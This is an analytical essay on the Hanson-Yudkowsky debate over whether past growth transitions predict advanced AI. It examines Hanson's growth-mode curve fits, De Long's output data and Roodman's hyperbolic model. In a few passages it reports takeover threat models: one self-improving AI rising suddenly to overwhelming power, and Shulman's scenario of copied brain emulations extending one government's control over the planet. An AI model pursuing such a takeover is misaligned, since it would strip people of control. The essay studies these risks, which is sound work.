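# Growth modes and optimization processes: two ways to extrapolate from past transitions to advanced AI

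## The dispute and the two lists of transitions

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about what the distant past implies for the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both divide history into a few very long regimes, with a transition from each to a much faster one, and both think that machines able to do what human minds do would start another transition. Hanson, an economist, measures the regimes by how fast total output grew. He expects the next transition to bring an economy that grows enormously faster, with no single project capturing the gains. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, looks at the processes that find rare designs that work well, first natural selection and later human minds. He thinks an AI that could redesign itself might depart from every earlier growth curve and leave everyone else behind.

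The answer affects what people should prepare for. Some people worry that one AI in one basement could take over the world within weeks. *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) grants that such extreme inequality would make it very important for the first such machine to be "friendly", but doubts that the inequality would be nearly that large.

### The exchange

Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University who had trained in physics and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In 2008 they both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias.

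The argument began before the blog. In an early mailing-list message, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson wondered whether the next century might bring an economy with a doubling time of weeks, and called the idea "fantastic and radical". By October 2005 the two were arguing on another list about whether anything in the past resembles AI closely enough to base a forecast on.

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, and on 20 June he summarised its historical argument in a short blog post. Hanson used "singularity" for each of the past transitions as well as the next one. Yudkowsky replied the following day with *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a mock-Platonic dialogue in which Plato reasons that death resembles sleep, that sleepers wake, and that souls therefore live on in Hades. Hanson took the dialogue as a dig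 at his method and said so in *Parsing The Parable* (2008). On 23 June Yudkowsky sketched his own account of history, and Hanson criticised it the same day, before both went travelling.

The main debate ran through November and December. Hanson opened it on 12 November with a post about an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its improved tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can dominate most industries. Dozens of posts followed, including guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011. The institute collected the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI's very fast rise from modest to overwhelming capability.

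### Two lists

Hanson's list depends on the arithmetic of exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time, the time it takes to double, stays constant. An economy that produces 100 units a year and doubles every 15 years, roughly Hanson's figure for the modern world economy, produces 200 units a year after 15 years, 400 after 30 and 800 after 45. Output after *t* years is the starting output times 2^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time. If *T* is 15 years, the economy grows by about 4.7 percent a year.

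Hanson claims that *T* has stayed roughly constant for very long stretches, with a few sharp drops between them. He calls each stretch a growth mode. His list includes any event at which growth sped up, whatever the cause.

Yudkowsky instead asks whether the search process changed, meaning that something new began to produce good designs or an old process began to work in a new way.

| When | Hanson: jumps in the growth rate | Yudkowsky: changes in the search process |
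|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | – | First replicator, and with it natural selection |
| About 1.1 billion years ago | – | Sex (a smaller change within an era) |
| About 600 million years ago | Animal brains | – |
| About 2 million years ago | Humans | Brains with language and culture (he gives no date) |
| About 10,000 years ago | Farming | Writing, somewhat later (smaller change) |
| About 200 years ago | Industry | Science, somewhat earlier (smaller change) |
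| Future | A new growth mode, most likely from machine intelligence | Self-improving AI |

The right-hand column is neater than Yudkowsky's own account. He told the story over several posts, and when Hanson summarized it as a ranking of innovations by importance, Yudkowsky felt "a bit overinterpreted". He also acknowledged that some changes fit his scheme awkwardly. For example, he thought it was a matter of taste whether to say that cells changed natural selection itself or only gave it a richer set of designs to explore.

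The two lists overlap only at the arrival of humans and the future. Yudkowsky does not count animal brains, Hanson's earliest entry, because what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies, so nothing accumulates. Hanson calls this entry very speculative. Yudkowsky had not thought of farming as a major innovation until Hanson brought it up. He then granted that it mattered indirectly, since it supported perhaps a hundred times as many people, and later cities and specialised trades, but he thought that farming "sets too low a standard" for judging AI.

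Hanson and Yudkowsky mostly agree on the facts. When Yudkowsky described how the first self-copying molecule started natural selection, Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in the description, except that life more likely than not began before the Earth did. His list of four transitions still omits the origin of life. Yudkowsky did not deny that farming and industry sped up growth, but he objected to what is implied by grouping them with human brains and self-improving AI. He wrote that using one word for all four nearly finishes the argument before it starts.

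### Outside and inside views

Hanson defended his list as an outside view, a term he took from psychology. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguished two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view concentrates on the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events in the case at hand. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores most of those details and looks up how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out.

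Kahneman encountered the difference in 1976, when his team was writing a school curriculum and he asked each member to estimate how many months of work remained. People answer such a question by imagining the remaining chapters and meetings, which is an inside view. To take the outside view, the team had to ask how long other curriculum teams had taken. Inside views tend to be too optimistic because people don't imagine the particular things that will go wrong.

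That works well when everyone agrees on the class, but often they don't. An airliner can be classed with all aircraft, with others of its model or with the rest of its airline's fleet, and each class has its own crash rate. The choice is far more open for AI, and Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued over it in 2005. Yudkowsky then held that an outside view needs an obvious class, one where you can look up what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing, and that AI has none. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) answered that one can run statistics on any set of cases, and that even a crude outside view usually beats an inside one. He suggested the class of events that somebody had predicted while insisting that they were unprecedented. Yudkowsky thought this class was rigged, since Hanson could guess the result before counting any cases.

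Yudkowsky later called this problem "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). One commenter and Hanson had both taken the outside view of AI, but with different reference classes. The commenter grouped AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly never come true, and dismissed it, while Hanson grouped it with past jumps in growth and predicted another jump.

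Yudkowsky's alternative, which he calls the "weak inside view", is to picture the causes at work and accept only conclusions that the evidence favours very heavily. He thinks this is the best anyone can do when the underlying causes are about to change, because past totals are then no guide. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has flown one because they know exactly how each part behaves, but nobody knows the parts of a future AI that well. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power for a given price, which human engineers produced while thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, whatever the graph had shown for the last hundred years, but he would not say by how much.

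This is why his list has no doubling times. He says it had never occurred to him that his view should yield growth figures until Hanson asked for some at a conference in Oxford.

Hanson's reply was milder than the parable about Plato might suggest. In *Parsing The Parable* he denied that his was the only or the best outside view, or that it overrode any inside view, and said the two kinds are usually about equally valuable. He added that deep uncertainty is no special reason to prefer an inside view, since building a causal model also requires choosing a few factors and making assumptions about them. That seems right, and it is a problem for both men. Hanson has at most four cases, and Yudkowsky's causal story gives no numbers, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

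### Where they agree and where they part

On 18 November 2008, in the post *Setting the Stage*, Hanson listed what he took to be common ground. The main points were these:

- Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserves thought now.
- It will more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress up to 2008 did not point strongly to the next few decades.
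- Programmers might write it by hand, or engineers might scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer (whole brain emulation). Hanson thought emulation would probably come first, and Yudkowsky favoured hand-written AI.
- Long historical trends are some evidence about the future, but not strong evidence.
- Some people should be working on how to make such machines "friendly".

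Yudkowsky's published reply did not dispute any of this. He only said that credit belonged to the mathematician I. J. Good for the idea that a smart machine could repeatedly make itself smarter.

Both also expect very rapid change, although Hanson is the sceptic in this debate. In IEEE Spectrum, he forecasts that the world economy will double every week to every month after the next transition. Doubling every month would multiply output by 2^12, or 4,096, in a year. At today's pace of one doubling every 15 years, the same growth would take 180 years, and Hanson counts only ten doublings in the whole industrial era so far. His range may be a little too fast even on his own premises. He expects growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, as it did in the last two transitions, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. But doubling every three months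 would still make the economy 16 times larger each year.

Hanson was less certain of all this than the magazine made him seem. In the printed article, he says he expects such a break with the past, but he pointed out on the blog that his last draft had said only that one "may" come.

Both accept that growth could become startlingly fast, but they disagree about whether past doubling times tell us much about the next one. Hanson treats the earlier jumps as a sample and expects the next jump to look like them. Yudkowsky replies that human brains had the same basic design throughout farming and industry, and that a self-improving AI would change that. Such an AI, he wrote in June 2008, "would not be bound to one-month economic doubling times". By the same reasoning, he could well believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the next big invention were a series of drugs, each worth five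 IQ points. He objected to Hanson giving one figure for both cases.

Hanson answered that his figure was unconditional, an estimate for the next big innovation, whatever that turns out to be. He agreed that different innovations might bring different growth rates. Neither man had claimed that a fully self-rewriting AI would be the next transition, so the two forecasts need not conflict. Hanson also saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series would not continue roughly as before, and he thought still faster growth modes might follow within a few years of the next one. The two men therefore disagree less about speed than the tone of their posts suggests. They still differ on method, since Hanson starts from past growth rates and allows for a wide error, while Yudkowsky sees no reason to start from those rates.

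Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree more about who ends up with the gains. Hanson said their largest disagreement was over whether a single hand-written AI could go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Hanson expects rivals to copy, buy or rediscover whatever the leader finds, while Yudkowsky doubts that a self-improving AI would need to cooperate with a society of equals.

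In June 2008 Yudkowsky said that whether one project would gain control was "a separate topic" from the speed of growth, and logically it is. An economy could double every month with thousands of firms competing in it, and one project could in principle gain control without such growth. In November Shulman considered emulated human brains, the route Hanson thought most likely, and described how the first government to develop them could copy a few loyal and able people millions of times, have the copies improve themselves, and extend its control over the rest of the planet.

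## Hanson's series: world output as a sequence of growth modes

Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every week to month comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper he wrote in 1998 and revised through 2000. Hanson (1998) fitted a curve to two million years of world product, the total output of all human economies, and then asked what the next jump would look like if it resembled the earlier ones.

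The figures here are from the web revision of May 2000. The December 2000 version keeps the same two models but has more cautious wording. In May, Hanson concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. The December version, as quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, changed this to "could see", and the December abstract of Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* says only that the record "weakly suggests" a faster mode. However, the possible doubling time fell from weeks in the May abstract to days in the December one.

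### Building the series

Nobody measured world output before the last two centuries, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it from population. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), he multiplied population by estimated output per head. His population figures rise from 125,000 in one million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 900 million in 1800. For output per head since 1820, he used Angus Maddison's figures. For earlier years, he relied on a pattern in Maddison's data. Until the Second World War, world population grew faster when people were richer, by one percentage point for each extra $1,165 of yearly output per head (in 1990 dollars). De Long assumed that this relationship had held since prehistory, because people near subsistence turn any surplus into surviving children, and he used it to infer output per head from the rate of population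 growth.

De Long then adjusted for new goods. Maddison had valued past output at recent prices and given no credit for the invention of new kinds of goods. De Long estimated that three quarters of modern spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" applied a fourfold multiplier to the growth since then. Hanson used the series with the multiplier.

In this series, output per person only about doubles between one million BC and 1800, from $92 to $195, while population grows 7,200-fold. The early growth in Hanson's data is therefore mostly population growth.

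Hanson replaced De Long's figures for three dates before 10,000 BC, which came from a 1960 article, with two newer estimates. The first, based on genetic evidence, was about 10,000 people around two million BC. The second was half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered at 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points, spread very unevenly. Two of them cover everything before 10,000 BC, while De Long's table has 22 dates from 1650 onwards.

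The series has so few early points that anyone can calculate the hunting era's growth rate by hand. The population grew from 10,000 to 4 million in 1.99 million years, which is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The estimate between these two fits this steady rate well, but partly because Hanson placed it in the middle of its range. At either end of the range, growth in one part of the hunting era would have been 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast as in the other.

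For the time before humans, Hanson uses the size of animal brains. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body mass to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million. Brain volume is this relative size times body mass to the power 2/3, so it doubled 1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 0.0295 times per million years, or once every 34 million years. That makes 16 doublings since animals became common in the fossil record, about 550 million years ago. Hanson admits that this is not obviously growth in world product. He leaves it out of the curve-fitting but uses it in the forecasts.

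### Two ways to join exponentials

Hanson chose the curve that minimised the squared differences between the logarithm of estimated output and the logarithm of the curve. On a log scale, missing by a factor of two counts the same in 5000 BC as in AD 2000, whereas without logarithms the last few decades would dominate the fit.

His first model is a sum of exponentials. Every mode is present from the start, the later ones as tiny quantities, and each dominates once it has outgrown the slower ones. Four terms fitted well, with an average error that Hanson gives as 1.8 percent, and three fitted visibly worse. The 1.8 percent must refer to the logarithms of output, because De Long's data show output falling by a fifth between 1100 and 1300, and a sum of growing exponentials cannot fall. A hyperbolic curve, which speeds up continuously and here reaches infinity in 2004, had an average error of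 10 percent. However, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* interprets De Long's unadjusted data as continuous acceleration.

| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Begins to dominate | Doubling time, CES | Begins to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth (not fitted) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
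| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The 58-year mode is a problem. Hanson could not match it to anything in history, and he suspected that it was there only because a plain sum makes the industrial transition too abrupt. So he tried a second way of joining two modes *x* and *y*, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

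C(*x*, *y*) = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The power *a* sets how much the two modes compete or help each other. Suppose that each alone would produce 100. With *a* = 1, the total is 200. With *a* = 2.4, Hanson's estimate for farming and hunting, the total is only 133, because the modes interfere with each other. As *a* grows without limit, the total approaches the larger of the two. With *a* = 0.094, his estimate for industry and farming, the total is about 159,000. Here *x* and *y* are clearly two components of growth, each of which would achieve very little without the other, rather than the literal outputs of farms and factories.

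The effect on growth is easier to picture. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight of the new mode is *y*^*a*/(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*). This weight starts near zero and climbs to one as *y* outgrows *x*. A large *a* makes the climb abrupt and a small *a* draws it out. (Hanson says that at *a* = 0 the two growth rates add. Strictly they average, but he is right that the transition then never ends.)

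With Hanson's numbers, the weight of farming climbs from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years. The weight of industry takes about 430 years to make the same climb, from roughly 1800 to 2230. If the modes were simply added, it would take only 40. Hanson calls the farming transition the sharp one, though it took longer, because 2,400 years is about 1 percent of the hunting economy's doubling time, while 430 years is nearly half of the farming economy's.

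Hanson finds both powers sensible. Farmers and hunters wanted the same land and workers, so farming mostly replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and farms often adopted industrial technology. He recognizes that this can't be the whole explanation, because if the new mode doesn't contribute half of growth's weight until 2020, much of the modern economy outside farming still belongs to the "old" mode.

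The low power could also have a less interesting explanation, which is that countries industrialized at different times. Britain and the Netherlands came first, then the rest of Europe, then Japan and others, so the world total would change slowly even if each country changed quickly. The post *phase transitions and agi*, on the forum LessWrong, gives this as the reason the CES fit dates industry to about 2020. A commenter replied that growth in Britain itself also rose only gradually, and the author agreed that the transition was gradual even apart from its spread.

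Hanson prefers the CES model. Its average error is 1.7 percent, and its total squared error is 8.5 percent smaller than that of the sum. Both models have eight free parameters. If the errors at the 54 points were independent and normally distributed, this difference would favour CES by about eleven to one. The support is weaker than that because the errors aren't independent. For both curves, they rise and fall in waves of 500 to 1,500 years.

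### How fast the next mode would be

The extrapolation takes one assumption: the next jump in the growth rate will be about as large as an earlier one. Hanson measures each jump by how many times the doubling time halved. On the CES fit it fell from 34 million years to 224,000, a factor of about 152, or 7.3 halvings. The change to farming was 7.9 halvings and the change to industry 7.2. The next doubling time would then be one of these:

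- 6.3 years / 2^7.3 ≈ 0.040 years, or 2.1 weeks
- 6.3 years / 2^7.9 ≈ 0.026 years, or 1.3 weeks (from the unrounded ratio)
- 6.3 years / 2^7.2 ≈ 0.043 years, or 2.3 weeks (likewise)

Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from three ratios that happen to be close together, one of which compares the growth rate of brains with that of economies.

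The starting point is also less certain than it looks, because the world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years. In De Long's series it doubled every 15 years between 1950 and 2000. The fitted curve approaches a 6.3-year doubling time once the long industrial transition is over. Hanson still held this view in 2004, when Econlib's *nonlinear think* quoted him as saying that "the transition is not over yet" and that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. By the CES formula, growth should have reached nearly 6 percent a year by 2026 and should eventually approach 12 percent. Commenters on *phase transitions and agi* pointed out that growth seems instead to have slowed since about 1960, though the post's author thought that changes in the kinds of goods made this hard to measure.

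The sum of four exponentials gives a much wider range, though both models pass through nearly the same points. Its jumps are 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 halvings, and halving 15 years that many times gives doubling times of 0.1, 0.05 (about 20 days), 1 or 4 years. An economy that doubled every four years would grow by 19 percent a year, which is extraordinary by modern standards but far slower than doubling every 20 days.

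Most of that spread comes from the unnamed 58-year mode, which splits the industrial transition into two small jumps. If Hanson is right that this mode is an artefact, the two jumps can be merged into one, from a doubling time of 860 years to one of 15. Another jump by that factor of 57 would cut the doubling time to about three months. Without the 58-year mode, the sum still supports a very fast next mode, but one that doubles in weeks to months and not reliably in two weeks.

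The assumption does moderately well on the industrial transition. Somebody in the farming era who knew Hanson's first two jumps would have divided 909 years by about 150 or 250 and predicted a new doubling time of four to six years. This agrees with the 6.3 years of the CES fit but implies growth about three times as fast as observed.

The results depend on the data as well as the model. In March 2000 a reader on a mailing list, alarmed that the estimates included De Long's multiplier for new goods at all, quoted a draft in which Hanson had refitted the CES model without it. In that fit, an early mode that doubled every 1.4 million years gave way around 691,000 BC to one that doubled every 130,000 years. Some of the difference may come from the old population figures, since the dates in the draft still began at one million BC.

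Hanson's forecast was far less specific at first. Hanson (1998) announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that June, forecasting a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within the next 50 years. The four-term sum still gave a range close to this two years later.

### When it would come

To estimate when the next transition would come, Hanson assumed that a mode ends after multiplying output by about as much as an earlier mode did. He measured each mode's contribution by comparing output at its end with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then. On the CES fit, hunting contributed 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had already passed 9.2 by 2000.

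Hanson also tried counting only the doublings of a mode's own term while that mode dominates. Industry begins to dominate in 2020 and doubles every 6.3 years, so if it lasts for 7.6 doublings, as farming did, it ends 48 years later.

| Model and method of counting | Dates if industry lasts as long as an earlier economic mode | Date if it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of four, growth due to each mode | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
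| CES, growth due to each mode | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings while dominant | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had passed before Hanson published the table's figures. The two CES counts use the same curve and data but define a mode's length differently. On the first count the next transition was overdue, and on the second it was about 70 years away.

The method also gives poor dates for past transitions. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings. If farming had lasted for the same number, at 909 years each, industry would have taken over around AD 3200. That prediction is off by little more than one doubling, which at the farming rate is more than a thousand years. At the industrial rate a similar error would be only a decade or two, but the next error may not be similar. Cold Takes regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if the modes do follow a regular pattern,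 but sees no very strong reason why they should.

### A test on the data up to 1900

To test how robust the forecasts were, Hanson refitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to predict growth over the next century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000. De Long's estimates give 37-fold growth, from $1.1 trillion to $41 trillion, though the 2000 figure is a projection he made in 1998. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial transition at about 2060 rather than 2020.

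This result is awkward because Hanson's preferred model did worse, and the other puts the next doubling time anywhere between 20 days and four years. In defence of the CES model, he points out that its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, from 6.4 years on the shorter series to 6.3 on the full one. He concludes that the models estimate growth rates better than dates.

The agreement is striking because output in the late nineteenth century was doubling only about every 26 years. But both estimates come from the same formula and overlapping data, and nobody has observed the rate they estimate. The success of the other model also depends on De Long's multiplier. In his series without it, output grew about 19-fold in the twentieth century.

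The test doesn't show whether a new growth mode can be predicted before it begins. By 1900 industry was well under way, so both models only had to continue a transition that had already started. A test of prediction would have to use data from before 1700, and no curve fitted to such data could predict a new mode without the added assumption that modes keep replacing one another.

### Why a new mode starts

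Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't start earlier is that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Until then, the economy keeps growing at the old mode's pace. In a looser version, people discover new modes by chance, and a larger economy gives them more chances. Either way, the transition comes at roughly a given level of output, which is why Hanson counts doublings instead of years.

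He later found an example in research on early human culture, which he discusses in the Overcoming Bias post *Growth Mode Jump Example*. A small isolated group tends to lose skills over time because some are not passed on well. When enough groups live close together, they copy improvements from one another faster than they forget. Complex art and tools can therefore build up only above a certain population density. This is the mechanism Hanson needs, although his own series has no jump at that point.

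Hanson also has to explain why most inventions do not change the growth rate. Many things grow much faster than the economy for a while, but they normally slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. Hanson thinks a new mode begins when one of these fast processes changes the rest of the economy enough to keep growing at its own rate. The process should therefore be visible on a small scale before total growth speeds up. He suggests science as a candidate for the industrial era. The number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. He considers the match between this rate and later economic growth only weak evidence.

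Hanson's theory also holds that growth within a mode is steady, which he argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. A large improvement to one part of a complex device usually improves the whole only a little. The world economy has more interacting parts than any other human system, so the effects of individual inventions should average out. Growth slows as people use up the easy ideas, but it also speeds up because a larger economy can explore more ideas. Hanson saw no acceleration in Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003 that he could attribute to a particular technology.

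In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson reasoned that if the farming transition was like the industrial one, growth should have risen smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He welcomed archaeological reports of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

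These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but they fit his own paper less well, because with a power of 2.4, farming has almost no effect on growth until a few thousand years before 4856 BC. By the time he wrote the post, he had dropped that sharp contrast between the two transitions.

### The forecast in 2008

In his 2008 magazine article, Hanson used round doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years instead of those from the fitted curves. His jumps of about 250-fold and 60-fold come from these. Dividing 15 years by the jumps gives doubling times too long to match the full range of a week to a month that he printed. Dividing the 6.3 years of the CES fit by them gives 9 to 38 days, which is much closer. Hanson does not explain the range, but he may have combined the rounded jumps with the fitted doubling time. That would be a mistake, because an industrial doubling time of 6.3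 years implies a last jump of 144-fold, not 60-fold.

Hanson expected the change to take a few years at most. He wrote in another Overcoming Bias post, *The Growth Groove Game*, that past transitions took much less time than the old mode's doubling time but more than the new mode's. For the next transition, that means between weeks and 15 years.

Under the CES formula, if the economy's doubling time fell from 6.3 years to 2.3 weeks as gradually as in the industrial transition (*a* = 0.094), the new mode's weight would climb from 10 to 90 percent in about three years. With the power for farming (*a* = 2.4), it would take about six weeks. In the paper's illustration, a new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. In Hanson's IEEE Spectrum version, output begins to double yearly within three years of the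 first clear departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

The article's date for the transition, around 2075, again comes from the 16 doublings of brain growth. Hanson counted ten industrial doublings so far, which left six. At 15 years each, they would last until almost 2100. A date of 2075 requires doublings of about 11 years, so here too he seems to have relied on the CES curve, on which growth is still speeding up. The later post on Overcoming Bias gives a vaguer date, "within a century or so", for a change that takes less than five years and leads to doubling every month or faster. One reader complained that it is hard to hold anyone to such a forecast, since most of its readers will die before it can be proven wrong.

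The argument so far does not depend on AI, which Hanson introduces by asking what could raise growth across the whole economy. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a few percent of activity in rich countries, so even a very large improvement in one of them would not be enough. He dismisses advanced nanotechnology for the same reason, since it would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing equipment, which is tied to less than a tenth of American output. Wages, by contrast, directly account for about two thirds of income in rich countries, and a machine that could do most mental work would relieve the one shortage that affects every industry.

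According to Hanson, such machines would speed up growth in three ways, even if they were no cleverer than people. First, factories can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one, which could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. Second, the cost of labour would start to fall as fast as the cost of computing, which has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. Third, computers would improve even faster as more people and machines used and studied them. But if machines took over every task, wages would fall below what most people need to live on, while the wealth of land and business owners would grow about as fast as the economy.

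These reasons make faster growth plausible, but Hanson does not derive a factor of 60 or 250 from them. His 1998 formal model of growth with machine intelligence gave a smaller increase. According to figures a reader quoted in a comment on the Overcoming Bias post, machine intelligence raised growth in the model from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, for a doubling time of 18 months. Hanson wrote in 2000 that such models could give a doubling time of about a year "or even much less". The shorter estimates, of a week or a month, come from the historical series.

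## Whether output grew in steps or accelerated continuously

Hanson's extrapolation assumes that past growth came in separate modes. If growth accelerated continuously, the industrial revolution was a steep part of one long curve, and there are no jumps between modes to average. The main alternative to his series of modes is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level of output. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and, for most of history, more output fed more people.

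### Why the curve reaches infinity

Let *y* be output, and let *k* and *b* be constants:

d*y*/d*t* = *k* · *y*^(1+*b*)

Dividing by *y* gives the growth rate, *k* · *y*^*b*. With *b* = 0 this is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. With *b* = 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. For any *b* above zero, integrating gives

*y*^(−*b*) = *y*₀^(−*b*) − *b* · *k* · *t*

where *y*₀ is output at the start. As the right-hand side falls to zero, output goes to infinity. This happens at *t* = 1/(*b* · *g*₀), where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. The table shows three economies that all start by growing at 1 percent a year.

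| Output rises from | Years needed, *b* = 0 | Years needed, *b* = 0.55 | Years needed, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 69 | 58 | 50 |
| 2 to 4 | 69 | 39 | 25 |
| 4 to 8 | 69 | 27 | 12.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 69 | 18 | 6.25 |
| 1 to infinity | never | 182 | 100 |

Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.

Ideas can push *b* above zero because any number of people can use the same idea at once. In an essay for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the researcher David Roodman gave the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment it has two units of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. This allows four times as much investment, so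 each stock rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, to 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

### Kremer and Roodman

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but it stopped fitting the data long before that date. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, because people in most of the world were having fewer children as they grew richer.

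In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer developed a growth theory for the idea and tested it statistically. As Roodman (2020) describes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer assumed that income per person had usually stayed near subsistence, so population could stand in for output. He took a population series going back a million years and tested whether growth from one date to the next depended on the population at the earlier date. Using data up to 1960, he estimated *b* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Another of his regressions gave 1.03, which would make the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population.

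Roodman fitted a model to world product instead. His paper went onto a preprint server in May 2026, but the text is dated 15 June 2020 and the data end in 2019. His preferred series begins in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends at $73.6 trillion. He used Maddison's estimates of income per person from the year 1 onwards. He rejected both of De Long's adjustments because he saw no reason to credit new goods only after 1800 and doubted that the link between income and population growth in the industrial era held in ancient times.

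His main addition is chance. Informally, the growth rate in his model is *s* · *y*^*b* + *δ* plus a random shock, where *s* reflects investment and *δ* is a steady loss as things wear out or people forget them. A plague that shrinks the economy therefore also slows its later growth. In one set of 20 simulated histories, one economy takes off by 3000 BC while others still have not by AD 5000.

Roodman estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69.

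These figures are very sensitive to the choice of data. The median date ranged from 2041 to 2060 depending on which years were included, and with De Long's data up to 2000 it was 2022. When the series started in one million BC, humanity had only about a 2 percent chance of ever taking off under the fitted model.

The model also underpredicts output during the industrial revolution. When Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he had refitted the model each time to all the earlier data. Three underpredictions in a row suggest that something changed in the nineteenth century, as Hanson's account requires.

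Since about 1960 the model has predicted faster growth than occurred. If *b* is 0.55 and infinity is 28 years away, the formula for the blow-up date implies that the economy should already be growing by roughly 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent a year. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. Roodman reports this as a failure of the model and does not add a term to fix it. He says the slowdown could be permanent or a pause of a century or so. He also points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, such as technology, grows at a fixed rate. That is a fair reason not to treat steady growth as the natural state of an economy, but it does not support the blow-up date of 2047.

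### Was Hanson's comparison fair?

Hanson's best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10 percent, against less than 2 percent for his growth modes.

His models have eight free parameters and a simple hyperbola has three, but the extra five probably don't account for so large a difference in fit. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common way to penalize complexity, the penalty for five more parameters is about 20 points with 54 observations. If the errors were independent, cutting them from 10 to 1.8 percent would improve the score by about 185 points. The errors come in long waves, so the real improvement is smaller, but it would probably still outweigh the penalty.

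The choice of hyperbola is a bigger problem. Hanson fitted a smooth curve with no shocks, which becomes extremely steep as it nears the date at which output would become infinite. With *b* = 1, moving that date from 2004 to 2005 lowers predicted output in 2000 by a fifth. The slowdown of the late twentieth century therefore makes the fit much worse, and De Long's series has many data points in that period. Roodman's method is less sensitive to such deviations because it predicts each value from the one before. But he tested his model only against a single constant growth rate, so neither paper compares growth modes and hyperbolic growth on equal terms.

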